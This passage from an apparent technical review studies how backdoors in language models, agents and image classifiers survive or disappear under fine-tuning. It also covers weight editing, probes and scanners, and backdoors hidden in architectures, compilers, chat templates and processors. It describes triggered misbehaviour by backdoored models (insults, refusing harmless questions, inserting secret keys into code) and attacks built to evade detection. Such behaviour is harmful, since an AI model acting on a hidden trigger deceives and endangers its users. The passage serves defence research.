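The amount of training doesn't obviously explain the difference. In Huang's experiments, installing the second backdoor took roughly 1,700 to 2,000 steps, judging by the length of the first installation. The longest clean fine-tuning of the retriever took about 3,200 steps, with a slightly lower learning rate but many more examples in each step. If anything, the retriever had more training that could have removed its backdoor.

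The type of model is a more plausible explanation, though neither study tested it. An agent's payload is a long sequence of words and tool calls, and training can disrupt it at many points, for example by changing how the agent begins its reply. The retriever's backdoor only has to shift a question's embedding enough to change which documents match best, with no later steps that the agent's normal habits could disrupt.

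The similarity of the triggers probably matters too. Huang's agents announced every trigger in a similar way before acting, so two backdoors could easily share part of the route from trigger to payload, and training out one would then damage the other. A retriever does not announce its triggers, so its second trigger may have used a separate route, and removing it would then leave the first intact. But trigger type cannot be the whole explanation, since many of Huang's backdoors were erased by a second one with a different type of trigger.

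How the attacker trained the backdoor also affects its survival. Huang and colleagues took the five everyday-task backdoors that had persisted most strongly and retrained them on examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but adding the second backdoor erased four of the five, whereas the old versions had survived at 54% to 77%. Some of this drop could be a selection effect, because backdoors chosen for high survival would tend to do worse in any repeat. The result is still consistent with the disagreements over *Sleeper Agents*, where the source of the training answers and the optimiser changed the outcome.

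The retriever's original training may also have helped protect its backdoor from clean fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues had trained the retriever on poisoned examples mixed with ten times as many clean ones, of the same kind that the defender later used. The retriever may already have fitted such data well, so clean fine-tuning had little error to correct and changed the weights little. The developer's fine-tuning of the coding agents, however, taught tasks that the models were still poor at, and the larger weight changes this required may have damaged the backdoor.

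## What measurements inside a network show after removal

A reactivation test finds a dormant backdoor only if the retraining or altered trigger brings it back. Measuring activity inside the network might reveal remnants of the backdoor without having to guess what will reactivate it. Two attempts described earlier were inconclusive. The backdoor existence coefficient poorly predicted which backdoors would return after retraining, and layer-by-layer readings of cleaned agents contained trigger-related words that may have been meaningless. In both cases, it was hard to tell whether a remnant could still carry the payload or no longer did anything.

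### An old ability under a thin change

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to an ability that fine-tuning appears to have removed. They chose tasks simple enough to let them look for the ability inside the network. In the main task, a small language model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, and the letter was nearly always "a". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more "b" than "a", so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's as before and adding one.

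The model seems to have done that. It answered well only on strings where the shortcut worked, and it no longer counted a's correctly when asked. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues call such neurons a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that is still there. They also trained a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of one layer's activity, and it could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model.

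Retraining on the original task gave less clear results. When the original training had included plenty of b's as well as a's, the ability to count a's returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut case, where the pruning result is clearest, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had first learned to count only b's needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size, so the fine-tuned model had a modest head start.

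The researchers repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. Only one of three fine-tuning methods reduced twists to 12% of stories, matching a control model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models fine-tuned this way wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, in which case 56% would be nine stories and 31% would be five. The training error is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

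The wrapper result also depends on fine-tuning with a low learning rate. When the rate was a tenth of the original instead of a hundredth, the probe recovered less of the counting ability in the shortcut case. This fits both the prediction that stronger rewriting removes more and the sleeper-agent replications, in which higher learning rates removed backdoors much faster.

Later results on backdoors are mixed. The model that talked like a pirate until further training brought its backdoor back looks like a case where fine-tuning only added a wrapper. The image classifiers that researchers corrected with the true trigger mostly did not relearn their backdoors, so fine-tuning can do more than add a thin layer. A backdoor also differs from the ability it uses. A model that insults users after a trigger must be able to write insults, but so can a clean model. A defender has to remove the connection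 from the trigger to the insult, and finding that the ability remains does not show whether that connection remains.

### Features that recognise a trigger but control nothing

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested directly whether the parts of a model that respond to a trigger also cause the payload. They used two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had built in harmless backdoors that make the models continue an English text in French or German after a three-word trigger.

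The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a layer's activity x into a few active "features" out of many thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is feature j's direction, and hⱼ is how active that feature is. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then set these features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model would stay in English. Separately, they added a feature's direction to a prompt without the trigger to see whether the model would switch language.

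In the larger model, one feature in the attention output, where a layer gathers information from other words, perfectly distinguished texts with the French trigger from texts without it. Setting the selected features there to zero didn't reduce the amount of French, and adding one produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, detected the trigger almost as well and also controlled the behaviour. Setting them to zero cut French from 82% to 3% of triggered texts, and adding one produced French in 89% of texts without the trigger. At the last layer, the features mostly reflected the language the model had already selected, and removing them had no useful effect.

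A feature can detect a trigger without being part of a working path to the payload. If such a feature remains after fine-tuning, it counts as a trace of the backdoor unless a reactivation test brings the payload back.

Antoun and colleagues studied models whose backdoors still worked, and their tests would be harder to interpret in a cleaned model. Setting a feature to zero is informative only if the model still produces a payload to stop, which it doesn't after a successful removal. Adding a feature is still possible, but in the layer-by-layer runs this almost never produced German, even though the German backdoor worked. If adding a feature also failed in a cleaned model, that would therefore be weak evidence that the path was gone.

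Finding a feature that produces the backdoor's behavior wouldn't prove much either. When the researchers trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, they found features that switched ordinary prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. These were presumably features for the languages themselves, which a model without a backdoor would also have. An investigator would need to run the same test on a never-backdoored version of the model for comparison.

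A solver proved that the don't-care trojans left in the benchmark circuits could not change any output under the netlist's logic, but nobody has a comparable proof for a leftover feature in a large language model.

### Editing out a direction

In October 2026, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, presented a way to remove a backdoor by editing the weights, with no further training. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the defender to know the trigger. It compares a layer's average activity on triggered and ordinary prompts and turns the difference into a vector b of length 1, the "backdoor direction". If W is a matrix through which the layer writes its output, NEEDLE replaces it with

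$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b.$$

The columns of R are four directions associated with refusing harmful requests, and u is the component of b orthogonal to them. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², bᵀW′ is zero and the matrix can no longer write along the backdoor direction. The edit also leaves what the matrix writes along the refusal directions unchanged, because Rᵀu = 0 and therefore RᵀW′ = RᵀW. A smaller correction then compensates for edits in earlier layers.

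Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on two models, Gemma and Qwen, with about 4 billion parameters each. They built six attacks by combining three payloads (an insult, a refusal to answer harmless questions, and a fake secret key inserted into code) with two triggers (a made-up word and a statement of the year). The table averages ASR over the two triggers. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same 100 everyday examples with good answers, and the second kind added the trigger to each prompt.

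| Model and payload | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the trigger | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 100% | 11.3% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Gemma, refusal | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma, key in code | 98.5% | 96.5% | 87.8% | 0% |
| Qwen, insult | 100% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen, refusal | 98.3% | 95.8% | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen, key in code | 99.0% | 98.8% | 87.8% | 0% |

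Across all six attacks, NEEDLE reduced average ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. Clean fine-tuning left average ASR at 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, but it ran for only about 60 steps. These two averages combine very different results, since clean fine-tuning removed most of the insult backdoors and almost none of the others.

Fine-tuning with the true trigger beat NEEDLE on the insult and refusal payloads but failed on the code payload, probably because of the choice of fine-tuning examples. The code backdoor activates only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a request for code, and the model had already been trained to answer other triggered requests normally. Adding the trigger to everyday examples would therefore mostly repeat what the model already did, without constraining how it responded to triggered coding requests. NEEDLE calculated its direction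 from coding prompts, so it used more relevant data. The result supports the prediction that knowing the backdoor makes removal more complete, but the defender has to know the whole condition, not only the trigger phrase.

The backdoor direction overlapped with the refusal directions. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the insult backdoor scored 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen, while the refusal backdoor in Qwen scored 0.86. Editing out the backdoor direction without protecting refusal therefore weakened refusal too. In one Gemma model with the insult backdoor, the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose by 14 points, compared with about 6 points for NEEDLE. But when the payload is itself a refusal, protecting refusal may also protect part of the backdoor, which would explain the 13.5% left in Qwen.

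Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction can represent a backdoor, though they edited one direction in each of layers 12 to 34 and had to estimate it from the whole response. When they estimated it from only the last word fragment of the prompt in Gemma, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The direction seems specific to the attack. They translated it into words with the Jacobian lens, which Huang and colleagues used on cleaned agents, and got insults for the insult backdoor and words such as "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoor. Random directions gave unrelated words.

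Some backdoors remained partly active after the edit. With the year as trigger, the Qwen model still refused 15.5% of harmless questions, compared with 0.5% without the trigger. Other low attack success rates may not indicate a remaining backdoor. For one Gemma insult backdoor, the rate after editing was 3%, the same as without the trigger, because the scoring counted any response that contained certain keywords.

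Before the edit, triggered prompts in the Gemma insult model shifted activity at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. The edit returned this activity to the untriggered level, but it does so largely by design, so the result is not independent evidence of removal. After the edit, triggered prompts still differed somewhat from untriggered ones along the refusal directions. The edit also left the first 11 layers unchanged, so any part of them that detected the trigger presumably still did.

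The researchers did not test whether traces of the backdoor remained dormant in the network. They list as future work whether the backdoor returns after further fine-tuning and whether the model can relearn it.

### Probes and scanners

NEEDLE needs a known trigger, so a defender who doesn't have one must first find out whether there is a backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a simple detector for the original *Sleeper Agents* models. They took the model's activity after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", subtracted its activity after the same question answered "yes", and used the difference as a probe. A random prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher on the probe than a random harmless prompt 99.3% of the time (its AUROC).

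The probe hardly reacted to the trigger in questions unrelated to code, so it tracked whether the model was about to misbehave and not only the year in the prompt. It also found no difference in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the signal was unusually strong. The researchers thought the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the test models may have been too simple. All the backdoors in this experiment still worked, so the results don't show whether a probe would react to a dormant one.

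Newer scanners try to recover the trigger itself. The one in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise poisoned training examples, and on the distinctive patterns a trigger produces in their attention and output. It gets a model to reproduce memorised text, looks for fragments that recur and ranks them by these patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models.

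Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would still be

$$0.8^{13} \approx 5.5\%.$$

The scanner is also mainly for fixed trigger phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the scanner's sampling step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only one step of the scanner, but it shows that sampling from a model may turn up little about a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase.

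Other scanners search for an input that triggers the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one that reconstructs a possible trigger and payload, then scores the model by how often the trigger produces the payload. A high score is evidence of a working path from trigger to payload, not just a trace of the backdoor. But the search might also find a phrase that misleads a clean model, as happened with altered triggers on image classifiers.

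None of these error rates appears to come from models that were backdoored and then cleaned. On such models, a scanner that relies on memorised text could raise a false alarm if the poisoned examples stayed memorised after the backdoor was gone. It could also miss a dormant backdoor if the trigger no longer produced the patterns the scanner uses to rank fragments.

Someone checking a cleaned model may know the payload but not the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the payload to find the trigger. They tested triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods found the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

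A negative result is weak evidence because each method detects one kind of signal. Earlier work by Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's signal passed through the middle layers of the larger French-switching model in a form that ordinary language probes missed, even though the backdoor was fully working. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind making the same point about interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Nanda is optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

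Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months priority over its older aim of fully explaining how networks work. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They look for unwanted behaviour as it happens. Finding a dormant backdoor is probably harder, because it produces none until something reactivates it.

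## Where the comparison between chips and networks fails

Someone who knew only how trojans behave under resynthesis would wrongly predict the results of several backdoor experiments. The comparison with hardware makes a backdoor look harder to remove than it is in some respects and easier in others, so no single correction will fix the predictions.

### Forgetting by accident

A faithful resynthesis always preserves a trojan that permitted inputs can trigger, but fine-tuning may erase a backdoor. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, which means they tend to lose earlier knowledge rapidly and drastically when they learn something new, and a backdoor is part of that earlier knowledge. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) first demonstrated the effect.

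Fine-tuning can make a network lose abilities it was meant to keep, and this has no counterpart in circuit resynthesis. If design software resynthesised a multiplier and the new version could no longer multiply by seven, the equivalence checker would report an error.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* describes a case in which fine-tuning erased a backdoor by accident. The researchers took backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly. One that the attacker had made by editing the weights directly disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data.

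A network is less likely to forget during fine-tuning when it already has low error on the fine-tuning data. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective Amnesia* that a well-trained network has little error left on clean examples, so fine-tuning on them barely changes its weights. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds how much a network can forget in one step. With a constant step size, the bound is largest when the error is high, which is typically early in fine-tuning. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for why the coding agents lost most of their ordinary backdoors while the retriever kept its own.

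The direction of the weight change matters as well as its size, as in the first-order analysis by Zhan and colleagues. Zhu, Wei and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the clean task and the backdoor tend to move the weights in roughly perpendicular directions. Clean training could then continue for a long time without affecting the backdoor.

*Selective Amnesia* deliberately makes the network forget both its normal task and the backdoor by training it on clean images with random wrong labels. The defender then restores the normal task by training with correct labels. The paper measures success by the gap between clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). With clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, the gap reached about 90 points in under a minute, while older methods took around an hour to reach between 50 and a little over 70. However, this measure can't detect dormant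 traces of the backdoor.

A model can appear to have lost an ability that it still has. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises a study by Kotha and colleagues in which fine-tuning skewed the model's inference of which task it was given but did not erase the ability. The model that produced pirate speech until further training revived its backdoor may be an example.

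Forgetting also removes abilities the owner wanted to keep. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), a backdoored image-and-text model classified 63.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. After one kind of clean fine-tuning on other data, it classified only 48.4% correctly. A correct resynthesis preserves all of a chip's functions, including those nobody thought to test. Someone who predicts from hardware will therefore expect backdoors to survive more often than they do and will underestimate the damage from removing them.

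Accidental erasure may become rarer as developers get better at preventing forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces forgetting in language models mainly to the numbers used to score word fragments as possible next outputs, specifically the numbers for fragments that rarely appear in the new data. Its change to the training procedure prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting. The same change might well preserve a payload that uses unusual words. Other remedies might not preserve the backdoor. For example, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that slows learning only on weights that were important for earlier tasks. If a developer judged importance on clean tasks, the method would not protect weights that only the backdoor uses.

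### A chip cannot relearn its trojan

In the tests on image classifiers, retraining on a few triggered images restored most backdoors that a repair had suppressed. A finished chip can't regain a trojan in a comparable way, because its gates don't change with use. If a trigger detector were left over, an attacker might need to add fewer gates, but would still have to edit the design file or the silicon again.

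The comparison with hardware makes backdoor removal look more permanent than it is. A tester who followed the usual hardware procedure would apply the original trigger, see no backdoor behavior and stop, without testing whether the repaired network relearns the backdoor faster than a clean one.

### Inputs that are almost the trigger

Two circuit inputs that differ in one bit can have unrelated outputs. In the four-input circuit described earlier, the output on 1011 can't be inferred from the output on 1010, and a trojan triggered by a specific 128-bit value stays inactive if only 127 of the bits match. A neural network responds similarly to most similar images, so many slightly altered versions of a trigger may still work after a repair has stopped the original. Disabling one exact trigger can be enough for a chip, so predictions based on hardware are again too optimistic for networks.

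Chips do behave gradually in some ways, but mostly in their operating conditions, as the AES trojan did when its clock speed changed.

The smoothness of networks also makes it easy to overestimate how much of a backdoor remains. A correct circuit has no wrong outputs on permitted inputs, so a payload that appears after attempted removal is strong evidence that the trojan survived. Even a clean network has some adversarial examples, so altered triggers often fool it too. Someone who assumed a baseline of zero, as in hardware, would mistake those successes for backdoors.

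### Specification, reference and proof

A designer with a specification or a trusted reference can prove that a repaired circuit's logic is correct. Buyers of networks usually lack such a reference, but so do many buyers of circuit blocks, so this difference between chips and networks is smaller in practice. Even with a perfect reference, though, nobody could prove a large network correct in the way they can a circuit.

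Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show how hard the problem is. A model compiler turns a trained network into fast code for a particular processor, which makes it a rough counterpart of synthesis software. It may, for instance, replace

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \quad\text{with}\quad 0.1x + 0.2.$$

The two are equal in algebra, but a computer rounds at each step, so they can differ slightly in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore define three grades of equivalence between a model M and its compiled version C:

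- **Semantic equivalence:** M and C give exactly the same scores for every possible input.
- **Decision equivalence:** M and C choose the same label for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** M and C choose the same label for every input in a finite test sample.

Circuit designers routinely prove something like the first. For networks, Chen and colleagues found that three widely used compilers achieved only the third. The scores always differed, by about one part in a million or less, while the labels matched on all 100 random test inputs. A hundred matches is not much evidence. If the two versions disagreed on 3% of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement would still be

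$$0.97^{100} \approx 4.8\%.$$

An attacker can exploit the gap. Chen and colleagues made networks whose trigger had no effect before compilation but worked every time afterwards, although nobody had tampered with the compiler. Compilation didn't change the labels on clean inputs, and four backdoor detectors found nothing in the uncompiled versions. They also searched 100 of the most downloaded public models, with no attacker involved, and in 31 of them found inputs that acted as natural triggers after compilation.

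Proofs about networks cover less than proofs about chips. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, describe solvers that can prove that no input very close to a given clean example activates a hidden part of a network. The guarantee does not cover triggers that change the image more than that, and the proof takes too much computation for large models. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) proves a narrower property. Servers often process several users' requests together, and the paper's method checks from a model's structure that one user's input cannot affect another's output, which does not rule out an ordinary backdoor. More than 200 public models failed the check, apparently by accident.

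Hardware thus overstates how certain the owner of a network can be that a repair has worked.

### Finding the malicious part

Engineers can often identify the gates that an attacker added to a chip, at least before resynthesis rearranges them. A backdoor may instead share weights with a network's useful behaviour, which would explain why image classifiers lost accuracy after the stronger repairs. A defender who reasoned from hardware would expect to remove a backdoor with less damage to the rest of the network.

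This contrast has exceptions. Resynthesis can merge a trojan into the surrounding logic until no gate belongs to it alone, as in the four-input circuit, and some backdoors leave a clear trace in a network's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a rule for reading the trigger from a fine-tuned language model's weights. The researchers fixed the rule before applying it to new trigger designs and to two model architectures they had not used to develop it. It ranked the exact trigger first in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors.

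A defender who knows the trigger has what the most successful repairs needed, even without knowing which weights to delete. Removing the backdoor also doesn't have to damage the network. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, the proposed targeted method left CIFAR-100 accuracy practically unchanged at 63.9%, whereas clean fine-tuning lowered it by 15 points. How well the hardware comparison predicts the damage probably depends on how much the backdoor overlaps with normal features.

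### Backdoors below the weights

The comparison works best for changes below the level the owner rewrites, such as altered doping in a chip. Besides the weights, which fine-tuning rewrites, a network has an architecture (the code that defines its layers and how they connect) and needs a compiler and a processor to run. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu and colleagues dealt only with weights and suggested that existing methods for detecting hardware trojans could handle malicious logic in a network's structure or circuitry.

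In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, researchers altered an image classifier's architecture so that part of it responded directly to the trigger, whatever the weights were. The backdoor remained after long fine-tuning on Belgian signs. They then discarded all the weights and retrained the network on photographs of celebrities. The trigger still cut accuracy by a factor of about eight, to the level of random guessing, and in one example the network labelled every face as Will Smith. The same retraining removed backdoors that other attacks had put into the weights.

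Childress and colleagues compare an architectural backdoor to a trojan gate and cite a larger test by Langford and colleagues. In that test, an architectural backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2% after complete retraining on clean ImageNet data, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor.

Training can defeat some architectural backdoors. In the 2022 paper, a few epochs of training removed nearly all the backdoors from vulnerable architectures found by an automatic search. The durable version needed a direct path from input to output with no trainable weights that could cancel it. It could make the network give a wrong answer but not control which one. To defend against it, the paper suggests rejecting any architecture with such a path, looking for unusual components, or using software to find parts whose output always stays within the same fixed limits.

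Reading a model's code may not be enough to find a backdoor in it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models that handle images and text. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each altered file. Before any warning, 8 of the 14 preferred the backdoored version of one model, and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found it in the other. The short time made the search harder, but having only the relevant files to read made it easier.

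Briglia and colleagues then built a monitor that looks for abnormal changes in activity from layer to layer. It flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.9% of clean inputs for one model, and 100% and 2.6% for the other. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, if one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, the monitor would raise about 260 false alarms for each real one. The researchers also expect that an attacker who knew about the monitor could weaken the signal it detects.

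A malicious compiler can add a backdoor even later. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated one that is absent from the training data, the weights and the original architecture. It worked on 100% of triggered inputs and had no effect on clean ones. The image trigger was about as hard to guess as a random 300-bit number, so testing would not find it. If an owner fine-tuned the original model and compiled it again with the same compiler, the compiler would reintroduce the backdoor, much as compromised synthesis software could put a trojan into every new netlist.

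Clifford and colleagues considered several defences. Running the model a second time with slight noise added to the input could expose this trigger, but it doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger could survive the noise. Auditing the compiler's source code helps only if the owner has the source and someone reads it line by line. They conclude that the real solution is provenance, meaning evidence that shows where each part came from and that the compiled program matches the original model. Childress and colleagues recommend keeping a reference copy of the intended architecture and comparing the compiled model's structure with it, much like checking a netlist against a trusted reference.

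More recent papers describe other places to hide a backdoor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) puts one in the template that arranges a conversation into the format a language model expects. In a common file format, the template is stored alongside the weights and loads automatically, but changing the weights does not change it. *Evil from Within* (2023) puts the malicious part in the processor. A hardware trojan in a commercial AI accelerator replaced 30 parameters (0.069%) of a traffic-sign network while the network ran. This gave the network a backdoor without changing the stored model or the software.

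The table shows what an owner should expect at each level. The entries for templates, compilers and processors are inferred mainly from where the backdoor is, because the studies at those levels did not compare removal methods.

| Location of the backdoor | After fine-tuning | After training new weights from scratch | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sometimes gone, often dormant | Gone if the data are clean | New weights |
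| Architecture | Still there if no trainable weights can cancel it | Still there if no trainable weights can cancel it | Trusted architecture code |
| Chat template | Still there | Still there if the owner reuses the template | A trusted template |
| Compiler | Returns with compilation | Returns with compilation | A trusted compiler |
| Processor | Uncertain, because the trojan targets a particular model | Uncertain for the same reason | A trusted processor |

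Nobody knows how common such backdoors are outside the laboratory. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner had flagged public models as containing architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

### Whether to keep the comparison

The case for dropping the comparison is strongest for backdoors in the weights. The firmest result about resynthesis is that a reachable trojan always survives it, but a reachable backdoor doesn't always survive fine-tuning. The conclusions that carry over can be reached without studying chips. For example, it follows from the formula for the training error that clean examples don't constrain triggered inputs. The other differences between chips and networks bias predictions in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so a correct prediction may be luck. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* raises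 a related objection, that hardware trojans create threats with "no equivalent software counterpart". Architectural and compiler backdoors have since weakened that claim, but it still holds for much of what happens in silicon.

One reason to keep the comparison is that a good test for chips can be worth copying for networks even if the mechanism is different. Krieg's review of Trust-Hub showed why researchers should confirm that a trojan works before they count its removal as a success. The study of legible triggers applied the same rule by excluding a model that had lost its backdoor before the test. AES-T1100 lost its trigger but kept its payload, which is a reason to check the two separately in a network.

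Hardware testers also vary the operating conditions, a practice that transfers particularly well to neural networks. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes language models whose backdoor depends on the optimised software that runs them, though the weights are the same as in the ordinary version. Like the AES trojan at its normal clock speed, such a model could pass every test in the setting where its owner examined it. A test of whether a backdoor has been removed should therefore use the compiled model on the hardware where it will run.

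This argument supports borrowing tests from hardware, but not assuming that networks will give the same results. It is also limited because hardware has no equivalent of brief retraining, or of a matching network that never had a backdoor and so shows how often a clean network fails the same test. Researchers needed both to show that many repaired image classifiers still had dormant backdoors.
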